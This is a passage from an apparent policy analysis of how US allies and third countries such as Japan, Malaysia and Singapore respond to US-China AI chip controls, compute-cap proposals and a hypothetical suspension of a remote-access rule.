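Japan's diplomacy around the US-China summits of 2026 showed its fear of abandonment. In May, Tokyo reportedly tried and failed to persuade President Trump to stop in Japan on his way to Beijing. Trump called Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi four hours after leaving China. According to The Straits Times' *‘Japan Passing’?*, the 15-minute call did much to calm fears that he had made concessions at Japan's expense. In September, Takaichi met Trump two days before he received Xi Jinping. Kenichi Doi, a Japanese researcher quoted in The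 Korea Times' *Shadow of Xi summit hangs over Trump's high-stakes talks with Japan's Takaichi* (2026), said Tokyo's priority was to stop a US-China deal from harming its economic security or regional deterrence. Takaichi spoke with Trump again in November, before he met Xi in Shenzhen.

Japan also has reason to fear retaliation. In November 2025 Takaichi said that an attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, and China later restricted exports of rare earths and other goods with military uses to Japan. In September 2026 China began demanding deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical used in chipmaking, as Chan and Yamaguchi (2026) report in *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*. Beijing calls this an anti-dumping measure. The deposits show Tokyo that China can target Japan's chip industry, but the wider pressure followed remarks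 about Taiwan, so it is not direct evidence of how China would respond to new Japanese equipment controls.

South Korea's SK hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. The American controls of December 2024 restrict its sale to China whether or not Seoul agrees, because the factories depend on American technology. Roy (2026), in *Trump-Xi summit leaves Japan and South Korea feeling like bargaining chips*, argues that Japan and South Korea fear abandonment after seeing Xi's warm welcome in September, though this is a commentator's judgement rather than Seoul's stated position.

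Taiwan depends on Washington more than any other supplier does. TSMC makes almost all leading AI chips there, and since June 2025 Taiwanese companies have needed permits to export to Huawei and to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the November 2026 rule adds checks on factories that make advanced chips for designers in the newly restricted countries. If Trump gave up arms sales to Taiwan in exchange for a Chinese concession on AI, the harm to Taiwan would be far greater than lost chip revenue.

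The MATCH Act covers any friendly country that makes equipment on the American list. It does not name South Korea or Taiwan, so their obligations would depend on which equipment the agencies put on the list.

### Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf

Malaysia has promised to follow the November rule on chip shipments and rented compute. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that anyone who wants American chips has to comply with American rules, but also asked Washington to clarify them. A week later the second finance minister said, "We will comply."

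The government may not be able to keep that promise yet. On 1 December Johari told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and said he had asked Washington for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required permits for American AI chips leaving the country, but it requires no licence to bring them in. So customs officers have no reliable count of imports to compare with exports.

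A planned law would fill part of this gap. Johari announced it on 12 November, four days before the American rule, during a scandal over Megaspeed. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing Nvidia chips to China. The law would require data centres to disclose their operators, locations, electricity use and chip imports, and the bill should reach Parliament in 2027. However, Johari said in a reply quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* that the disclosure would cover only chips under American export controls, and that the ministry does not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers.

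Malaysian statements about chip smuggling are hard to reconcile. On 12 November Johari said that some data centre tenants had imported chips and re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*. Six days later he said he had seen no documents showing that any tenant had done so. He may have been repeating an allegation the first time, but a foreign government would struggle to tell what Malaysia had established.

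Singapore has a similar complaint. Its authorities said on 12 November that they had received "limited information or assistance" from the United States during a 2025 investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Both countries face American penalties if they tolerate evasion, yet each says Washington has not given it information it needs to prevent evasion.

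The rule also favours American companies, which do not need the new licences for chips sent to Malaysia if they meet the rule's reporting requirements. Analysts quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* expect demand there to shift towards American customers. A Malaysian official could conclude that Washington is using security rules to win business, even if it is not.

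No Gulf government appears to have objected publicly to the rule, perhaps because most of the region already needed licences for advanced chips. Entrapment has been a more immediate danger there, because drones damaged American-owned data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during a war that neither country had started.

### Displaced compute and neutral monitors

A host country can make a rival's promise to limit compute nearly worthless by hosting that compute itself. Industry sources estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1,400 MW of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, that 700 MW could power 500,000 chips, equal to a quarter of China's estimated domestic stock. The number of AI chips is uncertain because much of the capacity may run ordinary cloud services. A Chinese cap that counted only chips inside China would not cover any of the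 chips in Malaysia.

Malaysia could also help enforce a cap by comparing suppliers' shipment records with the number of chips its data centres declare. If suppliers reported sending 100,000 chips and the data centres declared only 92,000, inspectors would know they had to account for the other 8,000. Electricity records could not replace this comparison, because it is nearly impossible to work out how many chips a site has from its power use alone. Johari has not said whether operators would have to report serial numbers or admit inspectors. A register of American chips would leave out any that Huawei supplied.

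Malaysia buys chips from American companies and rents space to Chinese ones. These ties may make it seem a neutral custodian for chips held in escrow, but a government that depends on both sides may hesitate to punish either. Malaysia would also need a working register of the chips before anyone trusted it to hold them.

### Shared control by several states

One proposal would give smaller countries a permanent say. An international organisation would hold most of the world's frontier compute in a few secure facilities and develop AI there under common safety rules. It would at first make decisions much like the European Coal and Steel Community, which put six countries' coal and steel industries under a joint authority in the 1950s. Member states could also monitor the work and stop it, using shared off-switches or, in extreme cases, intervening alone.

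Sharing control of frontier compute with allies and third countries would reduce their fear of abandonment, because the United States and China could not settle its use without them. It could also increase their fear of entrapment, since one country's decision to intervene could draw the rest into a crisis. If 20 countries could each shut down the facilities, and each had an independent 2% chance a year of doing so by mistake, the chance of at least one false shutdown would be 33% a year. Requiring three countries to act would cut it to less than 1%. These figures would not hold if all 20 countries believed the same false report, because their mistakes would no longer be independent.

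The larger obstacle is getting the compute. Most AI compute is in the United States and China, and American companies own part of the rest. Supporters suggest that European countries start an open coalition and announce in advance what AI development they would act against. The coalition would have real leverage if it included the suppliers of lithography machines, chips and memory. But these suppliers use American parts and technology, and the MATCH Act shows how Washington could use that dependence against them. The proposal therefore works better as a later stage of an agreement between the United States and China than as a way to force one.

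### A suspended rule and a Chinese pause

Suppose Washington surprises allies and third countries by offering to suspend its remote-access rule for six months if China stops adding chips at its domestic data centres for the same period. This assumes the president can still suspend the rule, which the AI Overwatch Act's remote-access provisions might prevent.

| Capital | What it might infer | What earlier consultation could change |
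|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | The deal may have a hidden part about Taiwan or rare earths | Japan sees the full terms and can ask for a public statement that Taiwan is not included |
| The Hague | Washington relaxes its own rules when convenient but expects ASML's limits to stay | The two governments agree which controls are open to bargaining and who decides |
| Kuala Lumpur | Chinese customers are welcome again, and money spent on compliance may be wasted | Malaysia starts counting rented chips first and knows when the rule will return |

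A call after the deal might reassure Japan about American intentions, but only earlier talks could change the terms. For the Netherlands, even earlier talks might not be enough if the MATCH Act were in force. Trump could reward a Chinese pause by suspending an American rule, but if the Netherlands suspended an equipment control to match, the House version of the act would require the United States to reimpose its own.

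Malaysia's response would affect whether the bargain worked. If China's stock of 2 million H100e would otherwise grow 2.5-fold in a year, a six-month pause would prevent an increase of about 1.2 million. If Chinese companies rented another 250,000 H100e in Malaysia during those months, they would replace more than a fifth of the compute they had given up at home. The United States and China could count rented chips towards the Chinese total, but they would need Malaysia's records.

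Consulting more governments also carries risks, because each one can leak the offer, demand concessions for its support or try to stop the deal. The negotiators who persuaded Libya to give up its nuclear programme succeeded partly by keeping such parties out. Washington could limit these risks by tailoring each consultation to what the country has to do. Malaysia would need to agree to the counting rules before the pause began, while Japan would mainly need to know what was not open to negotiation.
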